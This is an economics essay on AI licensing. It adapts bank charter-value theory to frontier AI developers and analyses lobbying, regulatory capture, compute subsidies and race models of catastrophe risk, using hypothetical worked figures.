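Economists developed this argument to explain why banks fail. A bank's **charter value**, or franchise value, is the present value of the profits it expects to earn above its costs, including the cost of capital. In *Banks with Something to Lose*, Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996) describe an imaginary bank with little capital and almost no charter value that lends to a risky start-up. If the start-up repays the loan, the bank's owners make a large profit. If it defaults and the bank fails, the deposit insurer repays the depositors and the owners lose very little. But if the start-up becomes a profitable long-term customer, the bank has future earnings to protect, and its owners will probably avoid similar loans.

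American banks lost much of their protection from competition between the 1950s and the 1980s. In the 1980s almost 100 of them failed in an average year, the highest rate for fifty years. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether the loss of protection had reduced banks' charter values, and whether banks had responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital. An earlier version (1988) used data on 85 large bank holding companies (firms that own banks) from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that measures of risk rose as charter values fell.

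Demsetz and colleagues studied more than 100 bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994. They estimated charter value by comparing each company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, and measured risk by how much its share price moved from week to week. Companies with more charter value took less risk and held more capital. These companies made about as many risky loans as the others but spread them more widely. The researchers also compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in management that could explain both the high value and the low risk.

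Later evidence that a valuable charter makes a bank more careful is weaker. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, followed 626 bank holding companies from 1986 to 2003. Those with more valuable charters were more cautious in the early years, when charter values were low on average. The link weakened later, even though charter values had risen considerably. Furlong and Kwan suggest that banks by then held so much capital, and faced so much scrutiny from lenders and supervisors, that a more valuable charter made little further difference.

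Another possible reason is that some of the added value came from an expected government rescue. Furlong and Kwan think such expectations may have raised the value of the largest banks. Owners have no reason to protect profits they expect to keep even if the bank gets into trouble. Among very large banks in rich countries, a higher charter value was associated with more risk before the 2007–08 financial crisis, and with less risk during and after it.

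The theory is also disputed. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which stronger competition can make banks lend more cautiously, because thinner profits bring them closer to failure. Competition still makes banks less stable overall in the model, because lower profits leave them with less to absorb losses. The banking research as a whole makes it plausible that a valuable licence encourages care, but mainly when its owners expect to lose it if things go wrong.

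### A condition for taking care

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz modelled this argument in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000). In each period a bank chooses between a prudent investment and a gamble. The gamble earns less on average, but the bank keeps the winnings if it succeeds and the deposit insurer bears much of the loss if it fails. At the end of the period the regulator closes any bank that can't repay its depositors. A bank therefore invests prudently only if the extra profit it expects from gambling is no greater than the chance of failure multiplied by the charter value it would lose.

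A simpler condition of the same kind can describe a frontier licence. A firm takes care if

c ≤ qV

where c is the saving from cutting corners, q is the added chance of losing the licence as a result, and V is the value of keeping it. This is an adaptation of the banking model, not an established result about AI, and the figures that follow are hypothetical.

If the licence earns a rent of $2 billion a year and investors discount future income at 10%, the licence's value, V, is $20 billion. Suppose the firm could save $1 billion by skipping safety tests. It will run the tests if skipping them would raise its chance of losing the licence by more than 5 percentage points, because the expected loss would then exceed the saving. An increase of 10 points, for example, means an expected loss of $2 billion, while an increase of 2 points means a loss of only $400 million, so the firm would skip the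 tests. The same condition applies if the saving and the added risk recur every year.

V depends on how long the firm expects the rent to last. A laboratory that expects a rival's better model to wipe out its rent after three years values the licence at about $5 billion, and the added chance of losing it would have to reach about 20% to deter the laboratory from making the same saving. AI developers may well plan over such short periods, since new models overtake old ones quickly. Banks with long-standing customers could expect steadier profits.

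The rent created by policy is also only part of what a firm would lose with its licence. Demsetz and colleagues distinguish between charter value created by legal limits on competition and charter value created by a bank's own efficiency and relationships with borrowers. A developer with an efficient training method, or a data centre it could not easily repurpose, would lose money if officials revoked its licence, even if licensing had never raised its prices. A government could therefore remove the policy rent and still keep part of the deterrent.

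Safety rules can reduce V. Hellmann and colleagues found that making banks hold more capital has two opposite effects. It discourages gambling by putting more of the owners' money at risk, but capital is costly, so it also lowers future profits and makes the charter less worth protecting. If banks care enough about the future, the second effect is larger, and a stricter capital rule makes gambling more attractive. A licence condition that cost a developer $1 billion a year would halve V, but one that cost $50 million a year would reduce it by only $500 million, or 2.5%, so this problem would be minor for most of the duties in current AI laws.

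### How lobbying affects the deterrent

Lobbying can leave the deterrent unchanged, weaken it slightly or almost remove it, depending on what the firm lobbies for. The table starts with a licence worth $20 billion and a 10% added chance of losing it.

| What the firm spends money on | V | q | Largest saving deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lobbying | $20 billion | 10% | $2 billion |
| $5 billion, already spent, to win the licence | $20 billion | 10% | $2 billion |
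| $500 million a year to defend the licence | $15 billion | 10% | $1.5 billion |
| A campaign that weakens enforcement | $20 billion | 2% | $0.4 billion |

A firm can't recover the money it spent on winning a licence, whether it behaves well or badly, so that spending doesn't affect how it chooses to behave. Hellmann and colleagues use the same reasoning when they suggest that a government could charge new banks an entry fee equal to the rest of their charter value. The fee would discourage further entry, but a bank that had paid it would still have the whole charter to protect. Firms can therefore waste the full value of a licence competing for it, as in the contest models, without the winner becoming any less careful. But if the winner borrowed the money, its shareholders have less to lose. If it borrowed $15 billion against a licence worth $20 billion and officials revoked the licence,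 shareholders would lose only $5 billion and the lenders would lose the rest.

Yearly spending does lower V, because the firm would save that money if it lost the licence. Similarly, when the American government capped the interest banks could pay depositors, banks competed for customers by giving away toasters and opening more branches, which used up part of the profit the cap had created. This effect is very small so far for AI developers. Anthropic's reported spending on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $8 million a year. If a firm had to spend that much every year for ever to keep a $20 billion licence, V would fall by about 0.4%.

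Lobbying against enforcement is much more dangerous. In the table, cutting q from 10% to 2% lets the firm save $1 billion at an expected cost of $400 million, so it would pay up to $600 million for that change. It may need to spend far less, because cutting an agency's inspection budget or requiring officials to prove intent could greatly reduce q without a campaign that costs anywhere near as much as the rent is worth. Low lobbying totals are therefore poor evidence that the deterrent still works.

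A firm can also weaken enforcement without reporting any spending. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show that a firm may do better by promising regulators lucrative jobs later than by paying bribes. Everyone can see when the firm hires a lenient regulator, so her successors learn that it keeps its promises. In the model, banning such jobs completely is usually less efficient than making permission to take them depend on what the regulator reported while in office.

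A valuable licence also gives even an honest firm a reason to resist strict enforcement. If V is $20 billion, halving a 1% yearly chance that officials revoke the licence by mistake is worth $100 million a year to the firm. A better appeals process could do this, but so could a rule that makes revocation harder in every case, including when the firm is guilty. A firm will pay more for either reform when its rent is larger.

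### Whether officials would revoke the licence

The added chance of losing a licence, q, is the chance that officials detect the violation multiplied by the chance that they then revoke the licence. If they detect 40% of violations but revoke the licence in only 5% of those cases, q is 2%, and the holder takes the $1 billion saving.

In the bank model revocation is automatic, but in practice regulators have let insolvent banks stay open, and some of these "zombie" banks gambled in the hope of recovering. An agency that licensed only two or three frontier developers might be just as reluctant to close one. Hospitals, companies and the armed forces might rely on that developer's models, and its rivals could raise their prices once it had gone. Limiting the number of licences would then make each one more valuable but also harder to revoke. If a cap on licences doubled V from $20 billion to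 $40 billion but cut the chance of revocation by three-quarters, the deterrent would be half as strong.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that American officials will act against a leading laboratory. But customers could still use the company's other models, and the restrictions lasted less than three weeks, so the order is weak evidence of whether officials would permanently close a developer they had come to need.

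A shorter penalty is more credible but takes less from the firm. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act could suspend a model for 135 days before any renewal. If a suspension stopped all of a developer's business, a firm with a rent of $2 billion a year would lose about $740 million of it. Even if the suspension were certain, that loss would not deter a $1 billion saving unless customers who left for a rival stayed there. The lost ordinary return on the firm's idle equipment would add to the penalty.

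Bank regulators can punish owners without closing the business. When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, typically looks for a buyer to take over the bank's assets and debts, as Demsetz and colleagues explain. Depositors keep their accounts, while the former owners lose their investment. A government could order an AI developer to sell its models and data centres in the same way. But very few companies could run them, and most of those would be rivals that would gain market power from the purchase. The engineers might also leave. Even a bank's sale may not preserve relationships with borrowers that took years to build.

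### Disasters and hidden violations

The threat of losing its licence after a disaster does not deter a firm that the disaster would bankrupt anyway. Suppose skipping a test saves $1 billion and creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would do $500 billion of damage and bankrupt the developer. The expected loss to society is $5 billion. The developer's owners would lose their $20 billion licence in the bankruptcy whether or not officials revoked it, but a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of only $200 million, so they skip the test. To deter them, officials have to punish the skipped test before any disaster happens.

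A firm that expects to fail even without a disaster has still less reason for caution. American savings and loan associations, which were mortgage lenders, lost much of their charter value and capital around 1980. Many then used insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial property. If the investments paid off, the owners kept their business, and if they failed, taxpayers bore the cost. Hellmann and colleagues put the losses from the crisis at $180 billion, or 3.2% of national output. A licensed developer that is running out of money might take a similar gamble by rushing a release, however valuable the licence is to its competitors.

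Officials can punish violations early only if they find them, which is probably harder with AI than with banks. In the bank model, the regulator can't see every investment but can see at the end of the period whether the bank is insolvent. A safety shortcut that does no visible harm leaves no such sign. If a shortcut has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and officials would learn of it only from the disaster, the threat of revocation deters the shortcut only if it saves $20 million or less.

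*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing system based on American aircraft certification. Officials would authorise a large training run before it began, monitor it, and require the finished model to pass agreed experiments before release, which would give them several chances to catch a violation. But the first difficulty the proposal lists is that a developer might use a model without approval, for instance inside its own company, where outsiders would have no product to test. The proposal therefore recommends stronger whistleblower protection and better tracking of large-scale computing, both of which would raise the chance of detection.

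The threat of revocation can also make faults harder to detect. A laboratory that discovers a fault in its own model has to weigh its duty to report the fault against the risk to its licence. If reporting adds a 5% chance of losing a $20 billion licence, the expected cost of reporting is $1 billion. A more valuable licence would therefore give the laboratory more reason to avoid faults, but also more reason to conceal them. Officials could reduce the incentive to conceal faults by promising not to revoke a licence over a fault that the laboratory reports promptly and corrects.

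### How capture lowers the standard

Even a firm that fears losing its licence will do only what the rules require. If lobbying has removed a useful safety test from the rules, the firm can skip that test without risking its licence, so it can comply perfectly and still have poor safety.

Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, found that a legislature may weaken a standard to protect itself from capture. More obviously, capture can also lower a standard when a firm persuades officials to weaken it. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm knows whether its costs are high or low, an agency sometimes finds out, and Congress relies on the agency to tell it. A low-cost firm profits when Congress believes its costs may be high, so it has a reason to pay the agency to keep quiet.

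Suppose Congress pays laboratories to meet a security standard. A laboratory with good methods can meet it for $32 million, while one with poor methods needs $50 million. If Congress can't tell them apart, the better laboratory can claim to need $50 million and keep the extra $18 million. It would pay an official who discovered the truth up to that amount to keep quiet. Congress can reward officials for reporting the truth, but the reward has to match what the laboratory would pay them, and taxpayers fund it.

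Congress can make an official's silence less valuable to the better laboratory by lowering the standard for laboratories that report high costs. If the lower standard costs the better laboratory $8 million and the other one $18 million, the better laboratory can gain only $10 million by pretending to have high costs, so a smaller reward will keep officials honest. Laffont and Tirole (1988), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the low-cost firm's rent falls and nobody takes a bribe in the resulting equilibrium. An investigator would therefore find no corruption, even though the possibility of capture has lowered the standard.

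The original model describes a monopoly that puts effort into reducing its production costs, so applying the result to safety is an inference. The result is most relevant where the government pays for safety work or adjusts its demands to what each developer says it can afford. A uniform rule that ignores developers' claims about their costs gives them less reason to hide their true costs.

An opposing interest group doesn't always correct the problem. Laffont and Tirole add local residents who suffer from the firm's pollution and want it to produce less. If the firm's costs are high and the agency hides this from Congress, the firm produces less than it would if Congress knew, so the residents gain from the agency's silence. The two groups' influence adds up, and better-organised residents can increase the firm's rent. This result depends heavily on the assumption that Congress can't do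 without the firm's product. If Congress can close the firm, stronger residents may well hurt the firm, which is another reason a credible power to revoke the licence matters.

### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

A weak safety standard can be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety, and then the specialist can invest more. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

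In the simplest version, the final product earns revenue equal to its safety level, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split revenue equally, the model's equations give these results:

| Minimum safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
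| 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the specialist | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. The developer invests because a less safe product would earn less. Once the law requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, the developer can stop investing, because the specialist will provide all of it. The specialist still earns slightly more by complying than by leaving the market. Final safety therefore falls from 0.5 to the legal minimum of 0.49.

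The loss in this example is tiny, but a weaker rule causes a larger one. With a minimum of 0.38 for the specialist, the developer still does better by investing nothing, and final safety falls by almost a quarter. A minimum at or above the unregulated level of 0.50 can't have this effect. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in games of this form, whenever both firms receive a share of the revenue, some weak rule aimed only at the specialist will reduce safety. In a separate example with three specialists, the rule reduced safety in two of their three markets.

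Both firms would gain if both invested more, but each pays the whole cost of its own work and receives only half of the extra revenue, so without a rule each has too little reason to invest. Regulating both firms solves the problem because each can then rely on the other to invest, which they could not enforce themselves. This may explain why some developers ask for regulation.

The backfiring result requires the developer to have invested in safety voluntarily, which it does in the model because customers pay for a safer product. That assumption is realistic for a medical assistant that gives wrong answers. It is less realistic for an AI system that helps someone build a weapon, since most of the victims would not be customers. If the developer would have spent nothing on preventing such harm, a weak rule for specialists can't make it spend less. The model also assumes that both firms obey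 the law, so it leaves out the detection of violations.

A valuable licence would not prevent this kind of backfiring. A developer that leaves safety to the specialist has broken no rule, so q is zero and the size of V makes no difference. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois put duties on the developer, which the weak rule in the model does not. If Congress passed the House package's pre-emption clause, which would override such laws, but not the FRONTIER Act's duties on developers, American law would move closer to the arrangement that backfires.

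## How licences and subsidies change the race between developers

A valuable licence can make its holder more careful, but a developer's care also depends on its rivals. A developer that expects to lose most of its business by finishing second may skip tests it would otherwise run. If this caused a disaster, it would also hurt developers that had been careful.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s, in which case the winner gets 1. Otherwise it causes a disaster and every team gets 0. A team that loses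 to a successful rival gets 1 − e, so e measures how much a team minds losing.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But if it was going to win anyway, which has a probability of 1/n with n teams, it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

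s = μ/(e × n)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n). If μ and e are both 1, that chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. More teams make each one less likely to win, so each has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI.

Information about rivals increases the danger in this model. When two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The leader's safety then equals its lead divided by e (up to a maximum of 1), so a leader with a close rival takes large risks.

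That result counts against laws that rely on disclosure, but it depends on each team choosing its level of safety only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down or speed up at any time. If the danger is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader that gets too far ahead of safety research pauses. Hiding progress until release makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Laboratories repeatedly watch and respond to each other, so this model is probably the better guide to the effects of disclosure.

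### Cheaper compute

A compute subsidy makes both racing and safety research cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled how firms divide the extra compute between them. Each firm buys some compute to improve performance, Xp, and some to improve safety, Xs. Its performance, p, and safety, s, are

p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the firm is at each task, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The key parameter, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the firm spends more on safety.

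A firm's chance of winning, q, is its share of the total performance of all the firms. Safety, s, is the odds that the firm avoids causing a disaster, so an s of 19 means a 95% chance. In the main version any firm can cause a disaster, and the chance that none does, σ, is the product of their separate chances. The winner gets a prize of 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, every firm pays a cost, d. With compute priced at r, each firm therefore tries to maximise

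σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (Xs + Xp)

Substituting the performance equation into the safety equation shows that if a firm doubles its compute for both safety (Xs) and performance (Xp), its safety s is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ), so safety falls if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues found that the same threshold applies after identical firms have adjusted to each other, with cheaper compute lowering safety exactly when θ is greater than α/β. They tested this and their other claims numerically over many values rather than proving them.

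The table shows an example calculated from the model's equations for two identical laboratories. Both α and β are 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1. If there is a disaster, each laboratory loses an amount equal to half the value of the prize. A is set so that the chance of disaster is 9.8% before any subsidy.

| Who gets compute at half price | θ | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither laboratory | 0.5 or 2 | 9.8% |
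| Both laboratories | 0.5 | 8.7% |
| Both laboratories | 2 | 11.2% |
| One laboratory | 2 | 10.3% |

A very large subsidy to one firm, by contrast, can leave its rival barely able to compete. The favoured firm can then turn from performance to safety, and the chance of disaster approaches zero as the price it pays for compute does. But the subsidy may have to be enormous. In the example with a θ of 2, paying 90% of one laboratory's compute bill raises the chance of disaster to 10.6%, and paying 99% lowers it only to 9.1%. The result also assumes that better performance doesn't make the prize bigger. A firm that could earn more from a better model would have a reason to keep improving performance even without a rival.

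Subsidising the more careful firm can still raise the risk of disaster. Suppose one laboratory in the example thinks a disaster would do it harm equal to the full value of the prize, while its rival still thinks the harm would equal half. The chance of disaster starts lower, at 8.8%, but half-price compute raises it to about 9.3% whichever laboratory receives it. When the careful laboratory gets the subsidy, its rival cuts safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found that helping the more careful firm is reliably better than helping its competitor only when the competitor thinks safety is far easier to achieve and only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

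### Would a lobbied government choose the right firm?

A government would need to know θ to use a subsidy for safety, and nobody knows it. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved similarly with size, but that is weak evidence about the hazards of much more capable systems. If θ is high, the government would have to either give one firm overwhelming support or subsidise no one.

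Lobbying tends to produce modest subsidies, which can make a race more dangerous. Firms often campaign together for a tax credit that all of them can claim, as OpenAI's 2025 proposal would have allowed, and such a credit lowers the price of compute for everyone. Legislators also like to divide grants among several firms and districts. Suppliers may keep part of the money, which would make it even harder for any one developer to pull far ahead.

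If officials did choose a single firm, then judging by the contest models they would often choose the one with the most at stake, which is likely to be the market leader. That could happen to be the right choice. When one firm is better at producing performance and θ is fairly high, subsidising that firm is safer than subsidising its weaker competitor. When θ is low and any firm can cause a disaster, the weaker firm is the better choice, but it has less to spend on lobbying.

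A lobbying contest also favours laboratories that think disaster is unlikely. Suppose a grant would give its winner $10 billion if no disaster followed, and nothing otherwise. A laboratory that sees a 20% chance of disaster values the grant at $8 billion, while one that sees a 1% chance values it at $9.9 billion. If officials always favour the highest spender, the more optimistic laboratory wins about 60% of the time. Every applicant would claim to be careful, and officials can't easily check whether a laboratory uses subsidised chips for safety research or to build a faster model.

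### Eighteen months or 69

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up development. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but a rival may then win the commercial prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's future profits.

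A laboratory will accept another month's delay only if this reduces the danger by enough. In the model, that minimum reduction is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × Π/(Π + N × B)

where N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate, κ how much a month's lead improves a laboratory's odds of winning, Π the prize, and B the value that each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. N multiplies r because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The rest of the formula is the gain from taking the prize from rivals. Under a common rule that moves every laboratory together, nobody can gain a lead and everyone counts the full danger, so the minimum is only r.

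| Who sets the pace | Minimum reduction in danger per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing laboratories | 10.6% | 95%, the maximum | 14.6 months | 81% |
| A common rule for three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

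The White House Accord's internal controls and audits don't slow this race, because each laboratory can still choose its speed and gains as much as before from going faster. They could still make the race less dangerous. If audits made every laboratory spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the laboratories would raise their research share from 50% to 75%. A common rule with the same safety spending would lower the chance to 4%. Restraint by one laboratory would achieve much less than a common rule. If only one laboratory cut its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%.

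The calibration is illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from one scenario, a worked example from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so they are not findings. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on research, then set κ to produce that share. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. The fitting method fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The 69 months would also require laboratories to almost stop capability research for years. If a common rule could delay the end of takeoff by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%. The conclusion that competition speeds up development is more reliable than any of these numbers.

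The model's conclusion about the Accord also follows from an assumption, that laboratories respond only to changes in how much they gain from speed. If regular meetings made it easier to agree on a common pace, the model would not capture that effect.

### What people do when they fall behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) also tested how people behave in such a race, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The leader then won a prize, but could lose everything with a probability that rose with the share of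 rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. The clearest pattern was imitation. Players were considerably more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so.

The evidence about players who were behind is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe, but this effect was barely statistically significant, and not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. It also disappeared among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The experiment's original hypotheses were that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would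 predict their choices. The data supported neither, and the findings about imitation and falling behind came from later, exploratory analysis.

The rules also gave players who were behind a good reason to gamble. Only players who won or tied could lose everything, so a player who finished behind kept the earnings from every unsafe choice, whereas a real AI disaster could also ruin a developer that was behind. Every pair faced the same competition, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been safer with less of it. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that a rule that leaves one developer slightly behind may make that developer less careful.

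### Fewer developers and a larger prize

A cap on licences reduces the number of racers, which makes the race safer in most of these models. But it can also raise the prize for winning, because the remaining developers face less competition when they sell their AI systems.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the two effects can cancel exactly, because the chance of disaster depends on e × n. Suppose the winner earns $10 billion and a laboratory that loses to a successful rival still earns $5 billion, so e is 0.5. If a cap cuts the number of laboratories from three to two but raises the winner's earnings to $20 billion and leaves the loser's unchanged, e rises to 0.75. The product e × n stays at 1.5, so the chance of disaster does not change. Sharing the prize lowers e. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to show that firms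 would take more care if they promised to donate part of any enormous profit, because losing would cost them less.

A larger prize does less damage under Gan's formula. The calibration sets the prize at three times the value that each laboratory keeps anyway. If the prize rose to 5.8 times that value, going from four laboratories to three would leave them just as eager to race. But going from three to two would slow them however large the prize became, because each would have only one rival to take it from.

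This depends on the formula's assumption that the total danger at a given research share is the same however many laboratories there are. Gan also considers the case where each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger. A prize of four times the value each keeps would then be enough to make two laboratories race as hard as three did. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, from 75% to about 60%, because there would be one fewer dangerous project.

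The number of developers may also determine whether a subsidy helps. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects building human-level AI to do it more harm than good, because it would suffer from a rival's disaster even if it stopped. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but whether it makes the winning system more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that threshold. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the researchers think that limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain could let them pursue both safety and speed. The same few firms would benefit from both the cap and the subsidy, so they would have a great deal to lobby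 for.

### The rush to qualify

How a government chooses the licence holders can matter as much as how many it chooses. Suppose three laboratories are racing, and the government gives permanent licences to two of them based on their past safety records. Nothing the laboratories do now can change the decision, and the third has to stop. In Gan's calibration, with the prize unchanged, this scheme lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 27.7 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%.

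Suppose the government announces that in a year it will license the two laboratories with the most capable models. All three laboratories would keep racing until then, and each month's lead would be worth more than before. If the announcement doubled κ, the laboratories would use as much compute for research as they could. At that pace, the takeoff would shorten to 14.6 months and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 81%.

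To see how strong this incentive could be, suppose careful testing would take a laboratory three months and make it miss the deadline. Skipping the tests would bring in $300 million of extra sales but add a 2% chance of a disaster that destroyed its $30 billion business, an expected loss of $600 million. Without a deadline, the laboratory runs the tests. If meeting the deadline also wins it a $20 billion licence, the gain from skipping them rises to $20.3 billion. A disaster would now destroy $50 billion of value, but the expected loss rises only to $1 billion, so the laboratory skips the tests. In this example, any licence worth more than about $306 million would have the same effect. Charter value, which makes a licence holder more careful, can therefore lead applicants to skip testing.

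*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) contains the closest formal model of such a rush. Two firms each decide whether to release a system now or test it first, and a firm that releases first wins a larger share of the market. Both may release too early even when their combined profits would be higher if they waited. In some cases each firm rushes only because it expects the other to, which Choi, Jeon and Menicucci call a race driven by fear of missing out. A licensing deadline would add to the advantage of moving first. The opposite problem can also occur in the model, with each firm holding back to learn from the other's release, but a deadline worth meeting would make that less likely.

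Current AI laws create little rush, because crossing their thresholds brings duties instead of privileges and most developers would rather stay below them. The FRONTIER Act would give developers already in its top tier more time to hire an assessor than later arrivals, but that is a small reward. Subsidies already come closer to creating a rush. If Texas passed HB 167, data centres already certified would keep their tax exemption after its repeal, so operators would have a reason to get new sites certified before then.

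### Developers outside the jurisdiction

A national cap applies only to laboratories that the government can license. Suppose three American laboratories compete with two Chinese ones, and the American government licenses two of its three. The number of racers falls from five to four. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, but if they behave like domestic laboratories, the cap has no effect on speed in that calibration, because laboratories race at maximum speed whether there are four or five of them.

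A licence can also shrink a domestic leader's lead. In the Armstrong model with known capabilities, a leader 0.6 ahead of its rival chooses a safety level of 60% if e is 1. If waiting for approval cuts the lead to 0.4, its safety level falls to 40%. Limits on chip exports widen the lead when they slow a foreign rival, which could let the leader be more cautious. But the leader could also use the wider lead to earn more or to go faster. A foreign developer that has fallen behind may also become less careful, as some players in the experiment did.

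A government can extend its reach by licensing sales as well as training. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that put models on the European market. Such a rule does little to constrain a foreign developer that serves only its home market or works for its own government.

Researchers disagree about whether a foreign government would match a slowdown. Tan models the competition between the United States and China in *The Suicide Region* as a game in which each side gains by moving first, to explain why both are speeding up investment although they acknowledge that it could end in catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, and that cooperation carries much less risk. If governments believed this, they would worry less about losing, and e would fall. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might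 also apply to the two countries, in which case a high enough shared danger could restrain both. But each would need to see what the other was building, which is harder between rival states than between companies under one regulator.

Foreign governments may also match a subsidy. In the earlier example with a θ of 2, halving the price of compute for one laboratory raises the chance of disaster from 9.8% to 10.3%. If a second government then halves the price for the other laboratory, the chance rises to 11.2%, and neither laboratory has gained a lead.

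## Ways of allocating permits and subsidies that leave less to lobby for

Giving licences to the laboratories with the most capable models would speed up a race, but a government can choose licence holders in other ways. The method it uses also determines who keeps the rent from the licences and what firms can still gain by lobbying.

| Method | Who receives the rent | What firms can still lobby for | Does it select careful developers? |
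|---|---|---|---|
| Official judgement | The winner, less what it spent to win | The decision itself and the criteria | It can, if officials recognise care and resist pressure |
| Free grants to existing firms | Incumbents | The formula and the base year | No, it usually rewards past size |
| Lottery | A random winner, who may be able to resell | Who may enter, and whether winners can resell | No, unless officials screen the entrants |
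| Auction | Mostly the treasury | The number of permits, discounts and payment terms | No, it selects the firm that values the permit most |
| Published standard that anyone may meet | Nobody, if enough firms qualify | The standard, its exemptions and who certifies | Yes, up to the level the standard requires |

Unlike the other methods, a published standard makes permits less scarce. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a version for training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Any developer that submitted to oversight could train, while one that refused could not accumulate enough advanced chips. Officials would not choose among developers, so firms would have less reason to lobby them. But a standard doesn't limit how many developers qualify, so it can't replace a cap if the government wants fewer laboratories competing or less computing overall.

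### Five firms and one permit

Suppose five identical firms want a permit that is worth $5 billion to each of them. If officials choose the winner at their discretion and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total lobbying spending, each firm spends $800 million on lobbying in the Tullock contest model. In an auction, the firms bid the price up to $5 billion.

| Where the money goes | Judgement | Auction |
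|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | $4 billion | Nothing |
| Treasury | Nothing | $5 billion |
| Winner's gain after spending | $4.2 billion | Nothing |
| Combined loss of the four losers | $3.2 billion | Nothing |

Real firms seem to spend far less than the model predicts. If each spent $10 million, lobbying would use up only $50 million and the winner would keep $4.99 billion. The auction would then prevent little waste, and its main advantage would be that taxpayers received the rent.

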